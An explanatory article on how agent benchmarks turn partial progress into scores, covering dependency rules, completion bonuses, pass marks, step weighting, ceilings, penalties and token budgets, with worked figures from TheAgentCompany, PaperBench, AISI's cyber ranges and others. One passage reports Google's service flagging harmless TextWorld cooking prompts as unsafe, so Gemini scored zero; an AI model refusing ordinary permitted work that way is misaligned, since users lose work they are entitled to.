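The dependency rule also changes how the agents compare. GPT-Pilot lost about a third of its credit, while MetaGPT lost 70%, which suggests that much of what MetaGPT got right depended on something missing or broken. MetaGPT met about half as many requirements as GPT-Pilot when they were counted independently, but less than a quarter as many once dependencies were applied. GPT-Pilot's lead over OpenHands shrank from about seven requirements to one.

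The count with dependencies is more useful to someone who wants to use the software, since a chart of results is worthless if the agent loaded the wrong data. The independent count is better for finding out which skills an agent has, and it is safer when the graders are unreliable.

### A bonus for finishing

Xu and colleagues wanted to reward partial progress while still strongly favouring agents that finish. Their benchmark, TheAgentCompany, gives half the score for points and half for completing the whole task:

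score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if every checkpoint passes, otherwise 0)

The paper's worked example is a project-management task worth eight points. The agent moves unfinished issues to the next work cycle (two points) and notifies the people responsible (one point). It downloads some code but fails to run a script on it (one point out of two). It never writes the report or deals with the manager's feedback (three points). The agent earns half the points, but the benchmark halves the score for incomplete tasks, so it scores 25%.

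Under this formula, the last point is worth far more than the others. An agent with seven of the eight points scores 43.75%. The eighth adds the remaining 56.25 percentage points, nine times as much as any earlier one.

The best agent in the 2025 version of the paper, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39.3% and finished 30.3% of tasks. Its share of the work was higher than its score, because the published score is the average of the point fraction and the success rate. The point fraction was therefore 2 × 39.3% − 30.3%, or about 48%. Finished tasks account for 30.3 percentage points of that. The remaining 18 came from the 69.7% of tasks it left unfinished, on which it earned an average of about 26% of the available points.

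The bonus also makes the gap between a strong agent and a weak one look wider:

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied point fraction | 48.3% | 24.8% | 1.9 |
| Published score | 39.3% | 16.7% | 2.4 |
| Tasks finished | 30.3% | 8.6% | 3.5 |

Gemini did about twice as much of the work as GPT-4o and finished three and a half times as many tasks. Both comparisons are useful, but the ratio of their blended scores, 2.4, depends on the decision to weight checkpoint progress and task completion equally. A blended score makes sense when a leaderboard needs a single ranking and its designers care about both measures. Readers can separate the two here only because Xu and colleagues also published the success rate. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Agent Company*, a version of the benchmark for its own testing software, avoids the problem by reporting pass or fail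 and checkpoint progress separately.

### Pass marks

A benchmark can also set a pass mark below 100%. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENCYBENCH*, tested agents on 138 tasks grouped into 32 scenarios, such as building a board game over five increasingly difficult requests. Graders score each task from 0 to 10 against a rubric, and the agent passes with a 6. The paper reports both the average score and the pass rate, and they rank the models quite differently:

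| Model | Average score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.5% | 28.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 47.7% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9% | 28.1% |
| GLM-4.6 | 38.6% | 28.1% |

GLM-4.6 averaged 9 points lower than Claude 4.5 Opus but passed nearly twice as often. This can happen when some of an agent's scores are comfortably above the pass mark and others are far below it. On game development, the largest category, GLM averaged 59.2% and Claude 52.1%, so more of Claude's games may have fallen just short of the pass mark. GLM averaged only 11.9% on general coding, but a failed task lowers the pass rate by the same amount whether it scores 1 out of 10 or 5.

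The gap in pass rates may also rest on very few cases. Every pass rate in the paper is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that the researchers counted whole scenarios, even though their formula refers to tasks. If so, GLM passed nine scenarios and Claude passed five. (These rates allow the agent one round of feedback, so they are not the usual pass@1, which measures success in a single run.)

Pass rates can be very sensitive to where the pass mark is set. In the eight-step example, two runs stopped after five steps, or 62.5% of the task. Both pass if the mark is 60%, which gives a pass rate of 60%. Raising the mark to 65% would cut the pass rate to 20%.

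A pass mark is a good choice when it matches a real standard, such as what a customer would accept. Six rubric items out of ten seems unlikely to match such a standard in every kind of task. A board game could satisfy six items and still have a bug that stops the second player from moving. AgencyBench does need a cut-off somewhere, because a simulated user sends the agent feedback whenever its work falls below the pass mark.

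He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, apply the strictest possible pass mark to each subtask and then show what happens without it. Their benchmark, MemoryArena, tests whether agents remember what they learned in earlier sessions. In its travel-planning tasks, several people join a trip one at a time, and each wants something that depends on the others' plans, such as dinner with Rebecca on the second day or a better-rated hotel than hers. Planning for one new traveller is a subtask with up to 30 slots to fill. The two measures for a task with n subtasks are:

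hard progress = (number of subtasks with every constraint satisfied) / n

soft progress = (share of constraints satisfied in subtask 1 + … + share in subtask n) / n

No agent completed a whole trip. Gemini 3 Flash had hard progress of 0.01 and soft progress of 0.62, so it satisfied most of the constraints but almost never got one person's itinerary entirely right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had higher hard progress (0.06) but lower soft progress (0.44). Someone booking the trip would probably prefer Claude's few correct itineraries, although neither agent is much use. The soft measure is more informative for researchers comparing ways to improve an agent's memory, because nearly every hard score rounds to zero.

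### The highest point and the final state

Agents sometimes undo their own work. An agent might put the right goods in a shopping basket and then empty it while looking for the checkout page. A benchmark that scores the final state gives no credit for the basket, just as ALFRED would give none for a potato slice that the agent put on the counter and then removed. Scoring the highest point reached instead credits everything the agent had in place at its best moment.

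AgentBoard, the 2024 benchmark from Ma and colleagues, uses the highest point. For a goal with K subgoals:

progress after t steps = highest value of (subgoals matched in state i) / K, for i = 0, 1, …, t

One AgentBoard task is to put a clean egg in a microwave. It has four subgoals: open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises the agent's score from 0% to 25%, and the agent keeps that credit even if it makes no further progress. For tasks such as editing a spreadsheet, where the current state can be compared directly with the goal, AgentBoard instead scores the similarity between the two from 0 to 1, and again keeps the highest value.

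This matches how people judge progress, at least when they helped design the benchmark. Four of the paper's authors rated 60 runs for each of eight task types without seeing the automatic scores. For every type, their average ratings correlated with the automatic scores at above 0.95.

On hard tasks, the progress rate separates weak models, as Ma and colleagues intended. Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B had similar success rates, 2.1% and 3.9%, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rate separated models better. Fourteen of the 19 models had progress rates between 71% and 77%, while their success rates ranged from 11.6% to 39.0%. Presumably, almost any sensible purchase matches much of what the customer asked for, so models that can shop get similar progress rates even when they differ in how often they meet the full request, which the success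 rate measures.

The highest-point rule can also hide an agent's failure to stop. CodeLlama 34B made more progress than the smaller CodeLlama 13B (30.0% against 25.8%) but finished fewer tasks (7.6% against 10.0%). According to the paper, the larger model often failed to issue the "finish" command in tasks that involved tools. Its progress score fairly measures how far it got, but not whether it finished.

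The final state is therefore the right thing to score when someone will depend on the result. The highest point reached during the run suits research on what an agent can do, including safety research, where reaching a dangerous state would be alarming even if the agent then left it.

### Giving credit backwards

An agent that misses a subtask also fails every subtask that depends on it. If the end product is right, some benchmarks assume that the agent must have done the earlier steps, even if the grader found no evidence of them.

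Milsom (2025) uses this rule for some tasks and calls it "make-good" credit in *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, a master's dissertation that extends TheAgentCompany to financial work. In one simple task, the agent works out a client's net worth. It gets one point for reading the client's files, one for calculating the totals and two for saving the answer in the right place and format. A grader checks the log for signs that the agent read the files, but an agent that opened them in an unusual way might leave none. Under a make-good rule, a correct saved answer would still earn all four points.

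TheAgentCompany itself has a similar override for correct work that would otherwise get no credit because a grader misjudged an intermediate step. Both rules protect agents from overly rigid checks on how they do a task, but they also give full marks to an agent that guessed the answer or found it online. They work best when the final result is hard to get right by accident, such as a net worth calculated to the pound rather than a yes-or-no answer about a video.

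In two of its areas, web search and formal reasoning, MemoryArena bases success on the last subtask alone. In the search tasks, each subtask adds one more condition to a question, and the last one asks for the answer that meets them all. An agent can miss the early subtasks and still get the final answer, perhaps because the later conditions narrow the search. One agent, which looked up its past work with a standard keyword search called BM25, had a success rate of 28% and progress of only 9%. Under most scoring rules, success can't exceed progress, because finishing a task means completing all its parts. The 28% is the more relevant figure for a user who only wants the final answer.

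### Arithmetic and geometric means

All the rules so far let strong results on some subtasks make up for weak results on others. An agent that always completes the easy half of the subtasks and never the hard half gets a plain fraction of 50%, the same as an agent that completes each subtask half the time.

Crafter, a survival game that Danijar Hafner published in 2021 for testing learned agents, uses a rule that tells these two apart. The game has 22 achievements, from collecting wood to finding a diamond. The scoring starts with each achievement's success rate across many runs, s₁ to s₂₂, in per cent. It then combines them with a form of geometric mean:

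score = exp[(ln(1 + s₁) + … + ln(1 + s₂₂)) / 22] − 1

The added 1 stops a single achievement that the agent never unlocks from pulling the whole score to zero.

With only two achievements, an agent that unlocks each in half its runs would score 50%, while one that always unlocks the first and never the second would score about 9%. The rule also favours progress on rare achievements. Going from 1% to 10% on a hard achievement raises the ordinary mean as much as going from 81% to 90% on an easy one, but after Crafter takes logarithms, the gain on the hard achievement counts about 16 times as much.

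In the eight-step example, the success rates are 100% for the first three steps, 80% for the fourth, 60% for the fifth and 20% for the last three. Their ordinary mean is 62.5%. Their geometric mean, by Crafter's formula, is 50.2%, which is lower mainly because of the three steps at 20%.

This rule suits questions about breadth, such as whether an agent has learned all the skills in a game or only the common ones. It needs many runs at the same list of subtasks, so it fits a game better than a benchmark with hundreds of different tasks and one run at each. It is also a weak measure of whether an agent can finish the game, since an agent could have every skill and never use them all in the same run.

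### When the rule changes the ranking

WebArena-Pro shows how much the choice of rule matters among current agents. Kerboua and colleagues use a plain fraction with dependencies, and a task succeeds only when that fraction reaches 100%. For any score of this kind:

partial score = success rate + (1 − success rate) × (average credit on unfinished tasks)

The last term is often the most interesting part of a partial score, and papers rarely print it. Rearranging the formula gives the right-hand column below for six of the agents in the November 2026 results:

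| Agent software and model | Success rate | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT 6.1 Sol | 62.3% | 75.0% | 34% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% | 73.5% | 30% |
| OpenCode, Kimi 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 73.8% | 33% |
| GenericAgent, Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3% | 35.4% | 14% |
| GenericAgent, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 23.7% | 35.5% | 15% |
| GenericAgent, Gemma 4 26B | 22.3% | 36.6% | 18% |

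Ranking the agents by partial score instead of tasks finished swaps one pair in the top three. Claude Code finished five more tasks than OpenCode with Kimi, but OpenCode with Kimi has a partial score 0.3 points higher because it got further on the tasks it didn't finish. The partial scores also separate Codex from Claude Code, which tied on success. The order of the bottom three reverses, so the agent that finished the fewest tasks has the highest partial score of the three.

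These reversals mean little, because they happen when agents' scores are close together. With 300 tasks, a success rate near 60% has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, and Kimi's 0.3-point lead in partial score equals the credit for about one task. Codex still ranks ahead of GenericAgent with Gemma on both measures.

The rule for combining subtasks matters more in small groups of tasks, which people often use to judge what an agent is good at. On the 16 analytics tasks, Kimi finished 11 and Codex finished 10, but Codex had the higher partial score, 88.3% to 80.2%. A reader could pick Kimi as the better analyst because it finished one more task, or Codex because it earned eight more points of partial credit.

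The value of partial credit also depends on what happens to the unfinished work. Across the five strongest set-ups, 375 of the 633 failed runs earned some credit. In one failed run, Kimi gathered order and contact details from two applications and filled in a sales order in a third, but ran out of steps with the order still marked "Not Saved". Kimi has done most of the job if an employee will check the order and save it, but if the agent is running unattended overnight, the company is left without a sales order.

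## Scoring against a stated maximum

The 62.5% in the eight-step example depends on the decision to divide the task into eight steps. Another designer might think the first three steps too small to count separately and merge them into one. The task then has six steps, the five runs complete 6, 3, 3, 2 and 1 of them, and the mean falls to 15 of 30, or 50%. If the designer instead splits each of those three steps in two, the task has eleven steps and the mean rises to 40 of 55, or 72.7%. The agent's behavior is the same in all three cases, and its success rate stays at 20%.

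Every run completes the first three steps, so counting them more finely adds easy marks. Splitting the last three steps does the opposite, because only one run gets that far. The table adds a steadier agent, which stops after step five in every run:

| How the designer divides the task | Number of steps | Agent in the example | Agent that always stops after step five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 8 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
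| First three steps merged into one | 6 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| First three steps each split in two | 11 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Last three steps merged into one | 6 | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Last three steps each split in two | 11 | 50.9% | 45.5% |

The two agents tie on the original list of steps. Merging the last three puts the steadier agent almost seven points ahead, and splitting them puts it more than five points behind, though it never finishes the task in either case.

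Splitting a step is a way of weighting it. Let sᵢ be the share of runs that complete step i, and suppose the designer divides that step into nᵢ pieces, which an agent either completes together or not at all. Then:

mean score = (n₁s₁ + … + n₈s₈) / (n₁ + … + n₈)

Two pieces have the same effect as a double weight. A designer who doubles a weight has openly judged that the step matters more, while one who splits the step may not notice having made the same judgement. (There is a good reason to split steps, which is that a run can then get credit for half of one.)

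Benchmarks can limit this problem by nesting small items inside larger ones. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025), which tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, gives each paper a rubric shaped like a tree. The whole replication is at the top, the paper's main contributions are below it, and the requirements get smaller until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. A judge model passes or fails only the items at the bottom. Each higher item gets the weighted average of the items directly beneath it, so a designer can divide one item into five smaller ones without changing the original item's weight. Splitting the first three steps of the eight-step task this way would leave the mean at 62.5%.

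The rubrics range from 94 to 2,551 items, counting every level of the tree. The headline score averages the scores for the 20 papers, so each paper counts for 5%. If every item counted equally, the longest rubric would make up 23% of the benchmark and the shortest less than 1%.

What the maximum includes can affect a score even more than how finely it is divided. PaperBench checks whether the agent wrote the right code, whether the code ran and whether the results matched the paper's. A cheaper version, Code-Dev, keeps only the items about writing code. OpenAI's o1 model scored 43.4% on Code-Dev. The line that Starace and colleagues fitted between o1's scores on the two versions implies about 25% on the full benchmark, so leaving out the checks on running the code and matching the results raised the score substantially. Code-Dev scores also predict full-benchmark scores only weakly, with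 a correlation of 0.48.

### Equal points for unequal work

A plain count gives a five-minute step the same credit as one that takes all afternoon. Suppose an expert doing the eight-step task needs half an hour for each of the first five steps and two and a half hours for each of the last three, or ten hours in total. The agent's five runs then cover 10, 2.5, 2.5, 2 and 1.5 hours of work. The agent completed 62.5% of the steps, but those steps account for only 18.5 of the 50 hours, or 37%.

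Human time is a sensible weight for an employer who wants to know how much labour an agent could save, but measuring it takes a lot of work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses human times to compare its shorter computer-security tasks. According to its May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it timed experts on just over a third of these tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Timing every step within every task would take far more work.

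Human time is also an unreliable guide to how difficult a task will be for an AI model. AISI notes that models do poorly on some tasks that people finish quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. PaperBench weights each item by its importance to the paper, not by time or difficulty, so an agent that scores 50% has earned half the credit for importance and may have done much less than half the work.

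The length of a task depends on the unit used to measure it. *MAGMA-Bench* counts the successful robot skills, such as picking up an object or pressing a button, in an expert's solution, and its tasks range from 10 skills to 90. An agent controlling three robots can start three skills with one decision, so it may need far fewer decisions than the task has skills. Counting the expert's skills gives a task the same length however the agent schedules the work.

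A designer can also take the weights from data. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, tested language models on six games and scored them all from 0 to 100. The hardest was NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master and can take hundreds of thousands of steps to win. NetHack has its own points system, but points are a poor measure of how close a player is to winning. The researchers replaced it with a measure based on how often human players who reached the same stage went on to win.

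The same idea works on the eight-step task. Suppose 100 people try it. All of them complete step three, 80 complete step four, 60 complete step five and 20 complete the rest. Of the 100 people who completed step three, 20 finished the task, so a run that stops after step three scores 20%. A run that stops after step four scores 20 out of 80, or 25%, and one that stops after step five scores 20 out of 60, or 33%. The agent's five runs score 100%, 33%, 33%, 25% and 20%, for a mean of 42.3%.

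This rule gives little credit for easy early steps, and nobody has to invent the weights. But it assumes that agents get stuck where people do. Everyone in the example who completed step six also finished, so an agent that stopped after step six would score 100%. The rule can also give weak agents similarly low scores. The best model that Paglieri and colleagues tested on NetHack in 2024, o1-preview, averaged 1.5%. Such low scores fairly reflect how far those models were from winning, but they make it hard for a developer to tell whether one model was better than another.

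### Twenty-two steps out of 32

AISI also tests models on ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent attacks in a controlled setting. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports the mean number of steps and the number of finished runs:

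| Model | Mean steps | Share of the maximum | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 of 32 | 69% | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 50% | 0 of 10 |

It would be natural to picture a typical Mythos Preview run as getting about two-thirds of the way and stopping. The finished runs rule that out. Ten runs with a mean of 22 completed 220 steps in total, and the three finished runs account for 96 of those:

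mean of the unfinished runs = (10 × 22 − 3 × 32) / 7 = 124 / 7 = 17.7 steps

Three runs completed all 32 steps. If the published mean of 22 is rounded to the nearest whole step, the other seven runs averaged between 17.0 and 18.4 steps, so the mean is not typical of either group.

On average, Mythos Preview's unfinished runs got less than two steps further than Opus 4.6's runs. The six-step gap between the models' means comes mostly from Mythos Preview's three finished runs, which contribute 0.3 × (32 − 16), or 4.8 steps. The other seven contribute 1.2. A possible explanation is that the task has a difficult stretch somewhere past the middle, and that runs which get through it usually finish. This can't be confirmed from the mean alone, because seven runs that average 18 steps could all have stopped near step 18 or at widely different steps.

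By May, AISI had tested a later version of Mythos Preview and reported that it finished 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. If the later version's four unfinished runs got as far as the earlier version's seven unfinished runs, its mean would be about 26 steps. The success rate would have doubled while the mean rose by a fifth, so someone deciding how worried to be about the later version would get a very different impression from each number.

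Mythos Preview's best run in April completed 32 steps, matching the stated maximum. That maximum is a property of the range, not a model's result, and was 32 before any model had come near it. AISI's charts show the best run separately from the mean. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes one of these charts, in which separate dashed lines for two models' best attempts both reach 32.

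Once a model's best run reaches the maximum, its best-run score can't reflect further improvement. GPT-5.5 and both versions of Mythos Preview have best runs of 32, the maximum, although one of the three finished twice as often as the others.

### Parts of the task that the agent never reached

A run that ends at step 18 doesn't show whether the agent could complete step 25. This matters most when a test is built around its later steps. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system to test how models handle the technology that runs physical equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, but AISI noted that this was weak evidence about industrial systems because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections.

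A month later the newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs, so the earlier zero would have been a poor reason to reassure operators of such equipment. To test the industrial part directly, a designer could start some runs there, as Shridhar and colleagues did with household chores, and report those results separately.

Cooling Tower has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, so each step is worth 14 percentage points, while a step on The Last Ones is worth three. A model that scored 57% on Cooling Tower and 56% on The Last Ones would have completed four steps on the first and 18 on the second, so the similar scores would not show that it was equally good at both.

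Step counts can show where an agent stalls without showing why. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares models that anyone can download with those that only their developers can run. One downloadable model, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked a skill that the next part required, or it may have been unable to keep a long plan going. AISI says the step curves alone can't distinguish these explanations.

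The same comparison depends on where the maximum is set. If the range had ended at step 11, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 would have looked equally capable. They looked about equal on AISI's shorter tasks, which put GLM-5.2 four months behind the leading models. On the longer range, GLM-5.2 matched only the older Claude Opus 4.5, which put it nearly seven months behind. AISI gives the range result less weight because it has few ranges and many short tasks.

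*MAGMA-Bench* has a related problem when it tests how agents cope with faults. It schedules a fault, such as a failed grasp, for a certain stage of a robot's task, but the fault occurs only if the agent reaches that stage and uses a skill the fault can affect. An agent that stalls early therefore encounters few faults, and its score may barely change when the researchers switch them on. A reader could mistake this small change for robustness.

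An agent occasionally finishes a task without completing its early steps. AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates a better-protected company network. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that a set-up error let the models start further into the network than AISI had intended, so they could finish without the outer part. If AISI had scored the range against a fixed list of steps, a run could have achieved its goal without earning credit for the early ones. AISI would then have had to either give a finished run a partial score or credit the agent for steps it had skipped.

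Zero Energy also has no planted route. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the models found routes it had not planted. The lack of a planted route makes the range more realistic but a step count harder to define, because a designer can't list the steps of an unknown route in advance. AISI reports whether each model solved the range.

### Maximums that people don't reach

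A perfect score is sometimes impossible even when the stated maximum is 100%. A benchmark can contain an item that nobody can pass, for instance because the data it needs is no longer online, as happened with one CORE-Bench task. Such items lower the success rate much more than the subtask completion rate. If a benchmark has 50 tasks with 20 items each, and five of the tasks contain one impossible item each, a perfect agent would complete 995 of the 1,000 items (99.5%) but only 45 of the 50 tasks (90%).

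Many items that no agent has ever passed will be hard rather than impossible, so listing them isn't enough to identify the impossible ones. Every model had failed to finish the Cooling Tower range until May 2026, even though it was solvable. A designer can confirm that an item is possible by having a person or a program complete it. If the item depends on something that can change, such as a live website, the designer has to repeat the check.

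An item can also be impossible for one agent but not for others. BALROG includes TextWorld, a text game with tasks such as cooking a potato. Google's Gemini models scored zero on it because Google's service flagged the harmless prompts as unsafe. Since BALROG averages scores across six games, a model with a zero on one of them can score at most 83.3% overall. The zero fairly reflects what a customer of that service would get, but it doesn't measure how well Gemini plays text games.

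Even where every item is possible, experts may fall well short of the maximum. Starace and colleagues asked people with machine-learning PhDs to replicate three of the PaperBench papers. After 48 hours of work, they averaged 41.4%, taking the best of three attempts. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers. Treating 100% as the human level would therefore understate o1's performance relative to the experts, since it reached 64% of their score.

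The experts' 41.4% isn't a natural limit either. A full replication takes at least several days, so more time would probably have raised the score. The figure also comes from best attempts, so the average expert attempt scored no higher and probably lower. Using 41.4% as the denominator would be a mistake, because every agent's score would then fall whenever a person did better. Publishing the human score next to the agent's, with both measured against the same fixed maximum, avoids this problem. ALFRED reports both scores.

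### Scores above 100% and below zero

Some tasks have no natural maximum. A program can usually run a little faster, and a trained model can usually make slightly fewer errors. RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark from the research non-profit METR, contains machine-learning engineering tasks of this kind. It scores the starting solution given to the agent as 0 and a strong reference solution as 1. Other results are scored relative to those two points, so an agent that beats the reference solution scores more than 1.

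This avoids an artificial ceiling, but an average on such a scale no longer measures a share of the work. An agent that scores 1.8 on one task and 0.2 on another has a mean of 1.0, the same as an agent that exactly matches the reference solution on both. If the benchmark capped each score at 1, the first agent's mean would be 0.6. The uncapped mean is better for finding out whether agents can outdo experts, while the capped mean is better for someone who needs every task done to a decent standard and has no use for an exceptional result on one.

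Penalties affect the other end of the scale. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests chatbots' answers to medical questions. It is a test of conversation and not of agents, but its scoring rule would suit many agent tasks. Doctors wrote rubric items worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. The score for one answer is:

score = (points for all items the answer meets, including negative ones) / (sum of the positive points)

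Suppose the positive items are worth 10, 7 and 3 points, and harmful advice subtracts 10 points. An answer that meets the 10-point and 7-point items but also gives the harmful advice scores (17 − 10) / 20, or 35%. An answer that meets only the 7-point item and leaves out the harmful advice also scores 35%. An answer that gives the harmful advice and nothing else scores −50%. OpenAI allows negative scores for single answers but doesn't let the overall average fall below zero.

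This rule suits agent benchmarks because it gives no credit for doing nothing. If a benchmark deducts points for damaging other files, instead of awarding points for leaving them alone, an idle agent gets no points. The drawback is that answers of very different value can get the same total. A patient would much prefer the incomplete answer of the two that scored 35%. A benchmark that uses penalties should therefore publish the points gained and lost as well as the total.

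### Gains near the top

A fixed maximum makes steady improvement look like a slowdown. Suppose each new version of an agent misses half as many steps as the one before:

| Version | Steps missed | Score | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 20 points |
| 3 | 10% | 90% | 10 points |
| 4 | 5% | 95% | 5 points |
| 5 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 2.5 points |

When an agent cuts the share of steps it misses by the same factor each time, a chart of its scores flattens out as they approach the maximum. Plotting the share missed on a logarithmic scale would show a straight line instead. This stops working when the agent misses nothing, because a perfect score doesn't show how much harder a task it could have done.

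Scores near a test's maximum can hide a large difference between two models. The security company Irregular tested two OpenAI models on sets of separate computer-security tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. On AISI's Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. This comparison is only rough because the tests differ in more than difficulty.

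A gain can be small even when scores are well below the test's maximum. On Irregular's evasion tasks, the older model scored 51% and the newer one 52%. Almost half the scale was unused, so the maximum score can't explain the small gain, and the newer model was probably no better at those tasks.

AISI makes its shorter tasks artificially harder, which helps keep scores below the maximum. It limits each run to 2.5 million tokens, a small fraction of what it allows on its ranges. Even with this limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate its usual estimate of how long a task each model can handle. The limit keeps the models comparable, but AISI acknowledges that the resulting scores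 understate what they can do.

Designers can also replace the items. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's published results, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The new items may be harder. They are also too recent for the model to have seen much about them in training, so part of the old 100% may have come from memory. Either way, the old score was no longer useful for comparing new models.

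Making a test harder only delays the point at which models reach the maximum score. AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026, less than eight months after it had reported the first completed run of The Last Ones, and two models had already solved the new range in every completed run. Because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were tied, only speed and cost could separate them, much as the robotics judges had used time to separate their three leaders in 2015. Zorz gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was almost three times as fast at about 40% of the cost, a large improvement that the success rate could not show.

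## Budgets, repeated attempts and feedback during the run

AISI's 2.5-million-token limit lowers models' scores on its shorter tasks. A subtask score therefore reflects the test conditions as well as the model, including how long the model may work, how many attempts it gets and what feedback it receives on its results during the run.

If two of the runs in the eight-step example stopped after step five only because they ran out of tokens, and would otherwise have finished, a larger budget would raise the subtask completion rate from 62.5% to 77.5% and the success rate from 20% to 60%. If the agent was stuck at step six, more tokens would change neither rate, but the original scores would be the same in both cases.

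### What larger budgets buy

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets often ten to a thousand times the default. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) and HealthBench. Each model made ten runs per task. In five runs it was told each submission's score, and in the other five it saw only the message "Your answer has been saved".

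The other two benchmarks were AISI's set of 71 hacking challenges and The Last Ones, its 32-step network attack. The researchers reused earlier results for both, with five runs per task and up to 50 million tokens per run on the hacking challenges and 100 million on The Last Ones.

In the main experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. When the history of a run grew too long, the software replaced the older parts with a summary. It also ended a run if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

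The table shows what the extra tokens added, averaged over the six models. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Upper end of usual budgets (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
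| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising budgets above their usual levels would improve scores little on the two software benchmarks. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro but doubtful for TerminalBench, where they raised the budget by only 37%. The starting budget of 7.3 million also corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, the longest on the benchmark, while the median task allows 15 minutes. Most published TerminalBench results therefore come from much tighter limits than those in the table.

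The FrontierMath gain is the least reliable of the large gains. With 12 problems, each is worth 8.3 points, and the spread of the gain between models (11.0 points) was nearly as large as its average.

The researchers called a curve flat if, over the last doubling of the budget, it rose by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on the hacking challenges were still improving when they hit the limit. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within 16,000 tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving. The two that had levelled off were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which probably lacked the skills to get further, and the newest, Mythos Preview, which was already completing most of the steps.

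A flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit. When models got no feedback, between 92% and 100% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and not because it ran out of tokens. A different stopping rule, or a prompt that pushed the model towards new approaches, might have put the unused tokens to work. (More computation can also hurt: in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort usually lowered accuracy.)

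Newer models generally scored higher at the largest budgets. A rank correlation of 1 between release date and final score would mean that every newer model beat every older one. The correlation was 0.94 on the hacking challenges, 0.87 on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, 0.73 on Humanity's Last Exam, 0.41 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.07 on HealthBench. On the hacking challenges, TerminalBench and FrontierMath, newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in budget once they had begun to succeed. The other three benchmarks showed little or no such trend.

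McFadyen and colleagues also examined where the improvement came from and found that newer models solved more tasks at least twice in repeated runs on all six benchmarks analysed. The newer models solved those tasks more consistently on all but HealthBench, and used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore miss much of the difference between old and new models, because some tasks that only the new models can solve take more tokens than the test allows.

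### Feedback and when the agent stops

Because a model's first submission comes before any feedback, the researchers could measure how much later submissions added, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Gain from resubmitting without feedback | Gain from resubmitting with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
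| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

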